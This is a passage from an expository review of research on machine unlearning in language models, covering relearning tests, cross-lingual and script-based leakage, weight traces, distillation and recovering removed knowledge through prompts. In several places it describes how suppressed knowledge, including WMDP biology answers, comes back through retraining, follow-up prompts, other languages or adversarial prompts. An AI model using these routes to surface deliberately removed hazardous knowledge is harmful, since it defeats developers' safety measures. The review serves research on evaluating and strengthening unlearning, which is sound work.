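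The last row of the table is Ye and colleagues' own method. It edits one layer to change the model's internal representation of Stephen King into that of someone else, such as Donald Trump, so the model answers questions about King with facts about Trump. This method worked best in all four formats, but the model still scored 54% on multiple choice. The activation at the end of King's name triggers the change, so the edit probably leaves the stored facts about him intact.

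Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, ran a similar test on claims from research papers. They wrote eight questions for each claim, discarded those that failed a check, and divided the rest into two sets. Then they unlearned one set and tested the model on both. With 170 computer science claims and the model OLMo-3-7B, unlearning the first set with gradient difference cut exact answers on that set from 94.2% to 58.2%, but on the second set only from 89.2% to 88.2%.

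Some of Paul and colleagues' results don't fit their conclusion that forgetting stays largely within the trained questions. When they applied NPO with a retain term to medical claims in Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 26.7% on the trained questions and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the reworded ones. The model's MMLU score also fell from 64.8% to 47.3%, so forgetting may have reached the other wordings only because training damaged the model more broadly.

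### The part played by shared syntax

Unlearned answers can also come back when someone trains the model further on harmless text. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the sentence structure of the new text mattered more than its subject. Earlier researchers had thought this happened mainly when the new text was about the same subject as the unlearned answers.

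They fine-tuned a model on TOFU, made it forget 10 of the 200 authors, and then retrained it briefly. Their target questions asked for the full name of the author born in a certain city on a certain date. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors in nearly the same words as the target questions. To measure the resemblance between two sentences, they used

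similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one).

The average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for questions with the same wording about different authors, and 0.23 for other questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the same-author questions brought back none of the forgotten names, but retraining on the same-wording questions brought them back after a few updates. This is surprising because the same-author questions contained the missing names, while the same-wording questions contained no information about them. The names are arbitrary, so the model must still have had them in its weights.

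The explanation seems to lie in how the answers begin. Each one starts with "The full name of the fictitious author born in", followed by the city and date from the question, and then gives the name. Yoon, Hong and colleagues measured the loss separately for this template and the name, and found that unlearning had mostly suppressed the template. Retraining on other questions answered with the same template restored it, and the model then gave the name again.

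They then used GPT-4o to rewrite the forget questions with varied sentence structures before unlearning. This lowered the similarity to the same-wording retraining set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rewritten questions, the names no longer came back. The model's average score on three measures for the authors it was supposed to remember also rose from 0.16 to 0.31. Covering more of the possible paraphrases therefore helps, even if the forget set can never include them all.

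TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, so syntax may matter less for facts that a model has learned from varied text. But the team also reexamined an earlier experiment on knowledge about Harry Potter. When they retrained the model for the same number of steps on each set of text, meaningless filler restored about as much of that knowledge as passages about Harry Potter did.

A model can sometimes recover unlearned answers without retraining. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, used NPO with a retain term to cut Llama-3-8B's score on WMDP's biology questions from 66.9% to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. When they asked the model to reconsider its answers, the score rose to 52.8%. The original model's score did not improve when it was asked to do the same, so the gain probably came from knowledge that unlearning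 had suppressed.

RMU's score was more stable, at 26.9% before the request and 26.8% after it. But when Pan and Wang told the RMU model that an answer was wrong, it changed the answer only 18% of the time, while the original model nearly always did. The score may have stayed stable only because the model had become less responsive on this subject.

### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

A model that fails every reworded question may still hold the answer in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition of removal that does not depend on questions. Let *Y* be the answer to something that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If θ stands for the weights before unlearning and *U*(θ) for the weights afterwards, the method *U* has removed the answer if

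*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0.

*I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The equation means that if the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from random variation in training.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test. Retraining on the forget set, as Xu and colleagues did, would also teach the missing facts again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by using facts that are independent of one another:

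1. Apply unlearning to all the facts.
2. Divide them at random into a retraining group *T* and a test group *V*.
3. Retrain the model on *T*.
4. Measure its accuracy on *V*.

If unlearning only taught the model to withhold answers of this kind, retraining on *T* should undo that and improve its answers on *V* too. If unlearning removed the facts in *V*, retraining on *T* should not improve those answers.

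Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama-3-8B. Three of their datasets covered facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with near-duplicates removed. They presented the facts as plain sentences during unlearning and as multiple-choice questions during retraining and testing. *T* contained 628 facts and *V* contained 157. They also limited the strength of unlearning so that accuracy fell by no more than 5% on material the model was meant to retain.

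For every method and all three datasets, retraining brought accuracy on *V* back to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing already gives 25%. If the original model scored 70%, for example, 88% of that would be about 62%, which is still roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score. In one test with RMU, retraining still recovered the years even when unlearning was so strong that accuracy on the retain questions had dropped to 25%.

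### The birthdays that did not come back

Deeb and Roger's other dataset consisted of random names with random years of birth, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. In the first version of their paper, these facts also came back after retraining. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, they found that a few names appeared more than once with different years of birth. They fixed the data and reran the experiment. Accuracy after retraining was then less than 35% of the original model's for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but most of the information still came back after RMU.

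As a check, they took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and retrained it on *T*. It reached at most 31.2% on *V*. So two of the three methods left the model with little advantage over one that had never learned the dates.

Another experiment suggests that the relearning test can find birthdays that unlearning has only hidden. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half, so the knowledge must have stayed in the first half. The model's accuracy on the birthdays it was meant to forget still fell to 35%, but retraining quickly raised accuracy to 83%.

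Ordinary methods seem to have removed most of a set of arbitrary facts like Oakmoor's birthday, which is encouraging for removing facts of that kind. But arbitrariness probably isn't the whole explanation, because the exact year of a historical event is also close to arbitrary, at least for someone who knows only the period, and those years came back after unlearning.

The other difference is that the model learned the birthdays by fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger suspect makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. A well-known event appears many times in pretraining, in many contexts, and the model may develop several routes to its date, like the spare routes that Hochman and colleagues found. The model may have only one route to a birthday that it learned from a few sentences during fine-tuning.

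The wording of the forget sentences may matter too. In Deeb and Roger's examples, these sentences express each birthday in several ways, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965" and "In 1965, Aidan Li was born". That could help explain why TOFU's names, which the model had also learned by fine-tuning, came back after unlearning with a single template but not with varied ones.

One could separate these explanations by mixing random birthdays into the pretraining data and then trying to unlearn them. Until someone does, success at unlearning fine-tuned facts is weak evidence that a method can remove a real person's birthday learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger warn that their birthday results overestimate how well some methods work, and they tested only one dataset of this kind.

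The relearning test cannot show whether unlearning removed the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm from a model. The test needs a set of facts where knowing some doesn't help a model work out the others, and Deeb and Roger say that such a set is hard to build for an ability like programming. A model that recovered the algorithm after retraining on other string algorithms might have remembered it or worked it out.

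### Traces in the weights

Researchers can also look for leftover knowledge in a model's weights. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched two models with 7 billion weights each for columns of weights that promote words on a single subject. One such column promotes "Harry", "wand" and the first letters of "Hogwarts" and "Hermione". They kept a column only if adding random noise to it changed the model's answers about that subject but left answers about other subjects largely intact. They found 285 of these columns, which they call concept vectors.

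Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO changed what the models wrote but barely altered the vectors. The cosine similarity between the vectors before and after unlearning was 0.999, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

Hong and colleagues then tried damaging a concept vector directly. They scored how closely the model's answers matched its original ones, with 1 for a perfect match. In Llama-2-7B, damaging one vector gave a score of 0.53 for questions about its concept and 0.95 for questions about other concepts. Gradient difference gave 0.13 and 0.24, so it greatly changed the answers about other concepts too.

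The researchers also tried adversarial prompts, which are designed to get around a model's training. After unlearning with gradient difference, the average activity of the concept vectors was 2.14, compared with 2.50 in the original model. Most of the adversarial prompts raised it, in one case to 3.51. This suggests that they reached knowledge that unlearning had left in place. The exception was a prompt in a language with little training text. It lowered the activity, perhaps because the model uses different vectors for other languages.

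This evidence is limited because Hong and colleagues deliberately chose concepts with a clear vector, and many concepts may not have one. An unchanged vector also does not prove that the rest of the model is unchanged. If a model still scores 0.53 after losing the concept's vector, some of the knowledge must be stored elsewhere in the model.

### Training a fresh model from an unlearned one

If the old weights keep hidden knowledge, one solution is to discard them. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first asked whether a model that behaved exactly like a reference model would be safe from relearning. They trained a small model on English and Korean and a reference model on English only, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's output on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

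The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the reference model when both were retrained on it. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same output, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The same thing happened in an arithmetic experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. So two models can give nearly the same output even though one holds much more knowledge.

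Distillation trains one model to imitate another, and companies already use it to make cheaper models. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model and then distilled the result into a fresh one. The fresh model is trained only on the unlearned model's output, so it can't copy knowledge that never appears in it. It resisted relearning much better than the unlearned model, and in some cases nearly as well as a model never trained on the unwanted data. It did less well when unlearning left more of the unwanted ability visible or did more damage to the model's other abilities.

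Distilling into a fresh model costs a great deal of computation. To save some of it, Lee and colleagues start from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise.

Here α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β scales the noise. More damage slows relearning but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

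The results were weaker on WMDP, where Lee and colleagues used an existing model with 2 billion weights. The method slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between slowing relearning and preserving MMLU scores. Lee and colleagues had distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data, and they think a company with more computing power would do better.

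Even after perfect distillation, multiplication would be easier to recover than Korean. A model that knows only English can't work out the Korean word for "bridge", because the word is arbitrary. But multiplication of whole numbers is repeated addition, which the arithmetic models were supposed to keep. A capable enough model could therefore use addition to rebuild multiplication, even if distillation had discarded what the old weights held about it.

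## Forgetting in one language and asking in another

Translating a sentence from English into Hindi changes almost every word, the word order and the script while keeping the meaning, whereas rewording it in English usually keeps most of the original words. Translations are part of the paraphrase closure, and they are a severe test of whether an unlearning method acts on a sentence's meaning or only on its wording. The method fails if the answer is still available in even one language, because someone who gets it there can translate it into any other.

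Research on machine translation gave the first signs that neural networks don't keep a separate store of knowledge for each language. If they did, a fact learned in one language would not be available in another.

### How languages come to share meaning

*Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a single model that translates between many languages with one set of weights. A model trained to translate Portuguese to English and English to Spanish can also translate Portuguese directly into Spanish without training on that pair, which is called zero-shot translation. The model's internal activity suggested that it had developed a kind of interlingua, a common representation for sentences from different languages. Sharing weights also saves capacity. In the largest experiment, one model translated 12 language pairs only slightly worse than separate models did.

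English still served as a bridge in that example. Lample, Conneau and colleagues did without one in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017). They trained a model on separate collections of text in two languages, with no sentence matched to its translation. It scored 32.8 BLEU on image captions and 15.1 on English and French news (BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, from 0 to 100). Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues built a similar system in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017). By 2019, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre had reached 22.5 BLEU from English to German in *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation*, half a point better than the winner of a 2014 competition, which had learned from translated text.

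These systems train a model on two tasks. In the first, the model learns to restore sentences with missing or shuffled words, using one internal space for both languages. In the second, it translates an English sentence into rough French, then learns to recover the English from the French. The original English is a correct target even when the French is bad, so the model improves, produces better French, and can learn from that in the next round.

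This can work because words relate to one another in similar ways in different languages. "Monday" often appears near "Tuesday" and "week", as "lundi" does near "mardi" and "semaine" in French. A word's place in this pattern of relations can identify it without a dictionary, much as a theory can define a term implicitly.

The same idea works for separately trained models. Two such models represent the same text with embeddings, or lists of numbers, that look unrelated. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to convert one model's embeddings into another's without using any text that both models had embedded. They warn that someone who stole only the embeddings from a database could use this method to infer sensitive information about the documents. The result fits the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that different models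 converge on similar representations of the world.

In a multilingual language model, sharing between languages seems to be greatest in the early and middle layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested a model on antonym questions in nine languages. Neurons that tracked a concept such as "hot" were in the early and middle layers, while neurons that tracked the question's language were most common in the last layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) examined features, or recurring patterns of activity, in a model's response to 15 languages. Features common to nine or more languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers, and suppressing those common to all 15 made the model's predictions worse by a similar amount in every language.

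So a model seems to handle a question's particular words in its early layers, process the question in middle layers that many languages share, and put the answer into a particular language in its late layers. An unlearning method that changed the shared layers could work in every language at once, but one that changed only the early or late layers would leave the fact available to people who ask in another language.

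### Unlearning in one language and testing in 173 others

In the broadest test so far, *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) translated questions and answers from TOFU and another unlearning benchmark into 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of which have little training text. They also rewrote the English questions using 25 types of paraphrase, including a control that leaves the wording unchanged.

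For the main experiment, Skow and colleagues fine-tuned three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) on the facts in one language at a time, for 27 languages. They then used SimNPO, gradient difference or RMU to unlearn some of the facts in the same language, which gave 243 unlearned models. A method that badly damages the model can look thorough, and one that removes very little can look gentle, so they stopped each run as soon as it had closed 95% of the gap between the fine-tuned model and the reference model in the language used for unlearning.

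They then measured how much access to the facts was left in other languages. Let *p* be the average probability per token that a model gives to the correct answer. The residual access is

*R* = (*p*(unlearned) − *p*(reference)) / (*p*(fine-tuned) − *p*(reference)).

Suppose a model learned Oakmoor's birthday in English, and someone asks for it in Russian. The fine-tuned model gives the Russian answer a *p* of 0.50. The reference model gives it 0.20, because parts of any such answer are predictable. If the unlearned model gives it 0.35, then *R* = (0.35 − 0.20)/(0.50 − 0.20) = 0.5, so half of the access that training provided remains. The share removed is 1 − *R*.

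The table shows the average percentage removed, and the access left in the worst language when the question and answer were both in that language.

| Method | Question and answer in the original language | Only the question in another language | Both in another language | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 49.2 |
| Gradient difference | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 26.2 |
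| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 75.4 |

RMU removed all of the acquired access in the original language but only 63.5% when both the question and the answer were in another language. In the worst language, 75.4% of the access remained. Gradient difference removed an average of 110.5%, which means that, on average, the model assigned the correct answers a lower probability than a model that had never learned them. In its worst language, however, about a quarter of the access remained.

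These are shares of what the model had acquired, which was often little. Fine-tuning in one language raised *p* by 0.82 in that language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both were. A large share of a small gain may not be enough for the model to state the fact. But the gaps also appeared in widely spoken languages. Of 70 models unlearned with RMU, 27 kept the most access in Russian and 10 in English.

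### Changing only the script

In another experiment, Skow and colleagues kept the language the same and changed only the script. Hindi is normally written in Devanagari, but people also write it in Roman letters. They applied unlearning with Hindi questions in Roman letters and answers in Devanagari. For a question about which genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in, the correct answer's probability fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in Roman letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

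The pattern held over 16 runs with two model families and in both directions. Unlearning raised the loss on the correct answer more when the test question was in the same script as the unlearning questions than when it was in a different one. The difference was 6.05 with SimNPO and 8.26 with RMU. A rise of 6 divides the answer's probability by about 400. The answers were in Devanagari throughout, so the unlearned models could still produce them, and the methods had mainly broken the link between one written form of the question and its answer.

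The type of paraphrase mattered less. Skow and colleagues compared English rewordings of the same questions after SimNPO, counting how often each type gave the correct answer a higher probability than another type did. Changing modal verbs ranked highest in all three model families, with a higher probability in 67.6% of comparisons. The rate was 58.8% for changing how clauses are nested, 58.1% for changing the sentence form, such as turning a question into a request, and 41.7% for reordering the words. In one example, the correct answer had a probability of 0.827 with "Tell me the full name of the author born in Baku..." and 0.621 with a reordered question.

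The ranking is weak evidence that some rewordings get around unlearning. Modal-verb questions had a higher win rate before unlearning, 77.7%, so they may just be easier for the models to answer. They also covered only 28 questions. Changes to clause nesting are a better candidate, because their win rate rose from 54.5% to 58.8% after unlearning.

### Choosing which languages to unlearn in

The obvious remedy is to unlearn each fact in every language, but this requires translating every deletion request and harms the model. Skow and colleagues tried it on models that had learned the facts in six languages, using another language model to judge the answers. After unlearning in English alone, 55.3% of answers across the six languages still revealed the fact in full. Unlearning in all six cut this to 13.7% but raised the share of gibberish answers from 3.1% to 16.9%. With the best combination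 of three languages, 19.6% of answers revealed the fact in full and 12.9% were gibberish, and retained facts were damaged less than by unlearning in English alone or in all six.

COVER, the method for choosing such a set, needs no translations of the facts to be forgotten. It uses harmless questions to measure how closely the model associates each language with the others. Suppose the activations for an English question have a similarity of 0.90 with those for its Swahili translation and 0.75 with those for the most similar other Swahili question, giving a margin of 0.15. A large margin suggests that the model treats the two versions as the same question, so forgetting should carry over from English to Swahili.

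The simplest version of COVER scores a set of three source languages by taking each remaining language's largest margin with any of the three and averaging those margins. The full version also accounts for how well the set covers its weakest languages, and it weights each measure using 180 earlier unlearning results.

Picking the three languages that work best on their own is often worse than using COVER's selection, because they may all cover the same neighbours. For Llama, the three best were English, Spanish and Chinese, and 32.4% of answers still revealed the fact in full. With COVER's selection of English, Arabic and Japanese, 25.7% did.

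COVER lowered residual access in the remaining languages by 7.8% to 27.3% compared with the average over all possible sets of three languages. In the best case, *R* fell from 39% to 29%, so choosing languages carefully helps but leaves much of the problem unsolved. On news articles with human translations, the improvement was at most 6.1%.

Changing the unlearning method may help too. *μ²-Bench* (2026) tested LingTea, a method designed for multilingual models, against general-purpose ones. LingTea came first in 58 of 84 comparisons for the languages used in unlearning, and in 72 of 84 for languages held back for testing.

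### Why other studies report different amounts of transfer

Other researchers agree that forgetting carries over unevenly between languages, but they disagree about how much carries over. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 8 billion weights the TOFU facts in ten languages, then made it forget two invented authors in one language at a time. The forgetting stayed mostly in that language. For example, one author had won the Prix Goncourt. After unlearning in English, the model made up a different prize when asked in English but still named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. But after unlearning in French, it failed to name the prize in either language.

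Farashah and colleagues found that similar grammar predicted transfer best, but the correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40, so grammar accounts for about 12% to 16% of the variation. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports the same general pattern in three other models. Forgetting often spread between closely related languages, weakened across scripts, and could be stronger in one direction than in the other.

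Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, also taught their model each fact in ten languages, but found that forgetting spread widely. They used real events from after the model's release, such as Hurricane Helene, and paired each fact to be forgotten with a similar one to be kept, such as one about Hurricane Milton. They describe the forgetting as incomplete because it was always weaker in other languages than in the language of unlearning. However, after unlearning in one language, the models averaged only 1.2% to 6.5% exact answers in the others, compared with 7.4% for the reference model.

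Much of this was probably general damage. Even with the four methods that best protected the facts to be kept, exact answers about those facts in other languages fell from 70% to between 26% and 32%. Results also varied widely around the averages. When Shao and colleagues applied gradient difference in Bengali, the model's English answers still scored 0.519 for overlap with the correct ones, whereas unlearning in English left a score of only 0.009 in Bengali.

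The size of the forget set may explain part of the disagreement with Farashah and colleagues. Shao and colleagues asked the model to forget half of the facts it had just learned, which takes a larger change to the weights than forgetting two authors out of 200. But a larger forget set does not guarantee thorough forgetting. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) scored how far facts persisted across languages after NPO. The score was between 0.05 and 0.18 with the smallest forget set and reached 0.44 with larger ones.

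Shao and colleagues also found that rewording a question in the same language rarely brought back a forgotten fact, with scores changing by between −3.7 and +1.6 percentage points. Ye and colleagues got different results with multiple-choice and spelled-out questions, which changed the form of the answer as well as the wording of the question.

Unlearning stereotypes carries over between languages more easily than unlearning facts. Farashah and colleagues trained their model in English to answer "Unknown" to questions that invited a national stereotype, and stereotyped answers became less common in all ten languages. This may be easier than forgetting a fact, because the model only needs to learn a general habit of declining such questions. Without a term in the loss to prevent it, the model also tended to give neutral answers to unrelated questions. This is good evidence that a behaviour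 can spread between languages, but it does not show that the model lost its knowledge of the stereotypes.

### A shared meaning or separate routes

There are two possible explanations for why a fact unlearned in one language can still be recovered in another. The model may store the fact once, in a form that all languages share, and unlearning may fail to reach it. Or each language may have a partly separate route to the fact, so that blocking one doesn't block the others. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction: forgetting should transfer where languages use overlapping sets of weights, and leave traces of the fact where the overlap is incomplete.

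Experiments that teach a fact in only one language are the most informative here, because a model that learned a fact in ten languages may have stored it ten times. If it learned the fact only in Turkish, any correct answer in English must draw on what it learned from the Turkish text. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five languages. A model that had learned TOFU facts in Turkish scored 99% when asked in Turkish and 11% when asked in English. Training it to refuse the English questions, most of which it already could not answer, cut its Turkish score by 55 points. That training must have changed something that the Turkish answers also depended on.

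Another test suggests that models often have difficulty expressing the answer. When a model had learned facts in English and was asked about them in German, telling it to answer in English raised its score by 61 points. It could evidently interpret the German question and retrieve the fact, but could not produce the answer in German. Shao and colleagues found the opposite when they asked for answers in a different language from the question, probably because their model had learned every fact in all ten languages and so had nothing to gain from switching.

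Xiang and colleagues then compared the models' activations before and after unlearning. The early and middle layers still represented a question and its translation in similar ways, and most of the change was in the later layers. They recovered about half of the lost knowledge in one model and 90% in another by changing the activations, without retraining. Unlearning in these models had mostly kept the facts out of the output and left the representation shared between languages in place.

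If so, changing the shared stage should work better. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) found the layers where activations were most alike across languages and changed only one of them. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school subjects in seven languages, then used RMU to make it forget chemistry in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table gives average accuracy over all seven languages, in per cent.

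| Layer changed | Chemistry (to forget) | History and law (to keep) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 21.9 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 54.7 |
| 30 | 74.0 | 59.1 |

Changing layer 2 ruined the model in the four languages not used in the unlearning, and changing layer 30 did almost nothing. Changing layer 9 removed the chemistry answers in all seven languages and did little damage to the other subjects. This is the best evidence that a method can act on something the languages share. The result may also help explain why RMU transferred so poorly for Skow and colleagues, who applied it to the eighth layer of every model, whether or not the languages converged there.

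The choice of layer explains only part of the result. With SimNPO, changing layer 2 worked nearly as well as changing layer 9. In another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, changing the layer that Li and colleagues selected still left 15.8% accuracy on chemistry, compared with 33.7% for a late layer.

Li and colleagues also conclude that their method removes knowledge, because the correct answers no longer appear in the activations of later layers. But they changed one layer and froze all the others, so anything the other layers stored is still there. RMU's meaningless signal would keep the answer out of later activations even if the weights still held it. Accuracy on chemistry also fell below its level before the model learned the material, which was 3% to 12% depending on the language. A relearning test would better show whether the knowledge is gone, especially if it retrained the model in one language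 and tested it in another.

The evidence so far favours a mixture of the two explanations. Facts learned in one language seem to pass through a shared stage, which the usual unlearning methods often leave intact. But the Hindi experiment shows that even two scripts for the same language can have separate routes to the same fact. A fact that appeared in many languages during pretraining may also be stored in several places. This is largely untested, because nearly all the multilingual experiments used facts that the models had learned by fine-tuning. However, Elhelo and colleagues found signs of separate storage for different question formats within a single language, so different languages probably don't always share one store.

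For Oakmoor's birthday, it would be enough to erase the date everywhere the model stores it. The Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm could also be recovered through code, which these benchmarks do not cover, because a program that implements it is the same in Hindi as in English. Even if a model had lost every explanation and every program, someone could still describe the algorithm to it in any language it understands.

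## Giving the model a description of what it lacks

A user can give a model a missing fact by writing it into the prompt. A language model predicts each word from all the text before it, so a fact in that text can affect the answer even if it wasn't in the training data. Researchers call this in-context learning. If a prompt states that Ruth Oakmoor was born on 9 March 1961 and then asks for her birthday, a model can answer even if its training data never mentioned her. A prompt can also introduce a new concept. If it defines a "florp" as an even number one greater than a prime, a capable model can work out that 12 is a florp and 10 is not. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user has to provide the definition again.

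### Why perfect unlearning may not be enough

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that in-context learning defeats one of the main purposes of unlearning, which is to make a model incapable of something its developer wants to prevent, such as helping to build a weapon. They leave aside requests to delete personal data.

The paper illustrates the problem with a small world of animals. A cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, so that the model is as it would be if its training data had never mentioned tigers. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", so a user can write that a tiger is a big striped cat and then ask about tigers. Removing "striped" as well would make the model worse at handling zebras. Removing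 "cat" would only make the user's description longer, because the user could define a cat by its ears, eyes and tail.

Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". If *M* is the original model, *M*′ the unlearned one and *x* a question about the removed concept, they expect that

*M*′(description + *x*) ≈ *M*(*x*).

Better unlearning methods would not help, because even the reference model, which never trained on the concept, could recover it from the description. The paper's other example is a model that has lost the word "bomb" but kept its knowledge of chemistry. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to be imperfect, since the same request can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

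The paper contains no experiment, so the ≈ sign stands for an assumption. In defining in-context learning, the paper acknowledges that models cannot solve some tasks perfectly from a description alone. The tiger example also has a gap, because in formal logic, adding back a definition restores everything about a term only if the rest of the theory has kept that information in other words. A model that had never read about tigers could probably guess from "big striped cat" that they hunt, but it would not learn from the description that they live in Asia.

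### How much the user has to know

Ununlearning gives the user nothing new if the user has to supply everything the model then repeats. This is usually the case for arbitrary facts. Oakmoor's birthday is one of 67,200 equally likely dates, so identifying it takes about 16 yes-or-no answers. If the model has no clue to the date, the prompt must contain all of that information, and a user who can write such a prompt could work out the date without the model. A model that still holds part of the answer is an exception. If it has kept the date the bridge opened, a user who knows only that Oakmoor turned forty that day can get her birthday from it.

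A user who describes the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm may know much less than the model gives back. Many people could ask for a way to "find every occurrence of a pattern in time proportional to *n* + *m*" without any idea of how to do it. Similarly, in the bomb example, it is easier to say what a bomb does than to make one. Shumailov and colleagues' argument is therefore most worrying where the goal is easy to describe and the model can work out how to achieve it.

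The user also doesn't have to write the description, or even understand it. They could paste in a textbook chapter and ask the model to apply it. The model then only needs to read the chapter well enough to use it. Researchers have measured how well models do this by giving them the grammar of a language that barely appears in their training data.

### Learning Kalamang from one book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has fewer than 200 speakers and no presence on the internet, according to *LLMs for Translation* (2025). A model asked to translate it is in roughly the same position as one that has unlearned it perfectly.

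In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. The book is a roughly 500-page grammar of Kalamang, which the linguist Eline Visser wrote to describe the language rather than to teach it. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the other materials as a bilingual word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. A model gets some or all of this material in its prompt and has to translate new sentences between Kalamang and English.

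The usual score is chrF, which compares short runs of characters in a translation with those in a correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for translation from English into Kalamang. Tanzer and colleagues' best result was 45.8, when the whole book did not yet fit in a prompt. A linguist who did not speak Kalamang scored 57.0 using the same kind of materials. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the whole book in its prompt, scored 59.1.

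The comparison is weak evidence that the model overtook a person. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that the test had only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy, and that the linguist may have learned from them while translating. In the Gemini study, the person who provided the human translations also rated them against the model's. It is much clearer that the materials help. Shaw and colleagues found that another model, GPT-4.1, scored 17.4 without them and 58.2 with the grammar and the sentence pairs.

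### Which part of the book does the work

Visser's grammar contains explanations and more than a thousand translated example sentences. Aycock and colleagues separated the two and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the model's translations with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words.

| In the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
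| No materials | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 | 9,000 |
| Book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| Book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |

For translation into English, the book's examples alone did as well as the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, they scored 3.6 points lower, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues set out the examples more neatly, with a word-by-word analysis of each. The explanations, which make up about four-fifths of the book, did worse than a plain word list in both directions.

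Aycock and colleagues also counted how many of the distinct words in the test sentences appeared in each prompt. This count predicted the translation scores well, and the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the extra words they contained.

One of the book's sentences shows why words might matter so much. It begins *bal se sor=at na*, where *bal* means "dog", *sor* means "fish" and *-at* marks the fish as the thing eaten. The rule about *-at* is short and applies to many nouns. But no rule implies that *bal* means "dog", because the link between a word and its meaning is arbitrary. Someone who wants a model to regain a language has to supply these links almost one at a time.

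Explanations can even make a model's translations worse. Aycock and colleagues repeated the test with Guarani, a South American language that was probably in Gemini's training data. Translating into Guarani, the model scored 26.6 without any materials, 25.8 with only the examples from a grammar book, and 22.2 with the whole book.

Grammatical information did help with other tasks. In one, the model had to analyse Kalamang sentences piece by piece, as in the example with the dog and the fish. It got 40.1% of the pieces right with the whole book, 45.4% with the examples alone, and 46.1% with the examples and a standardized list of grammatical features, such as word order, in place of the book's explanations. The improvement over the examples alone is small, but it suggests that the form of a description matters as well as its content.

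### A human reader with the same book

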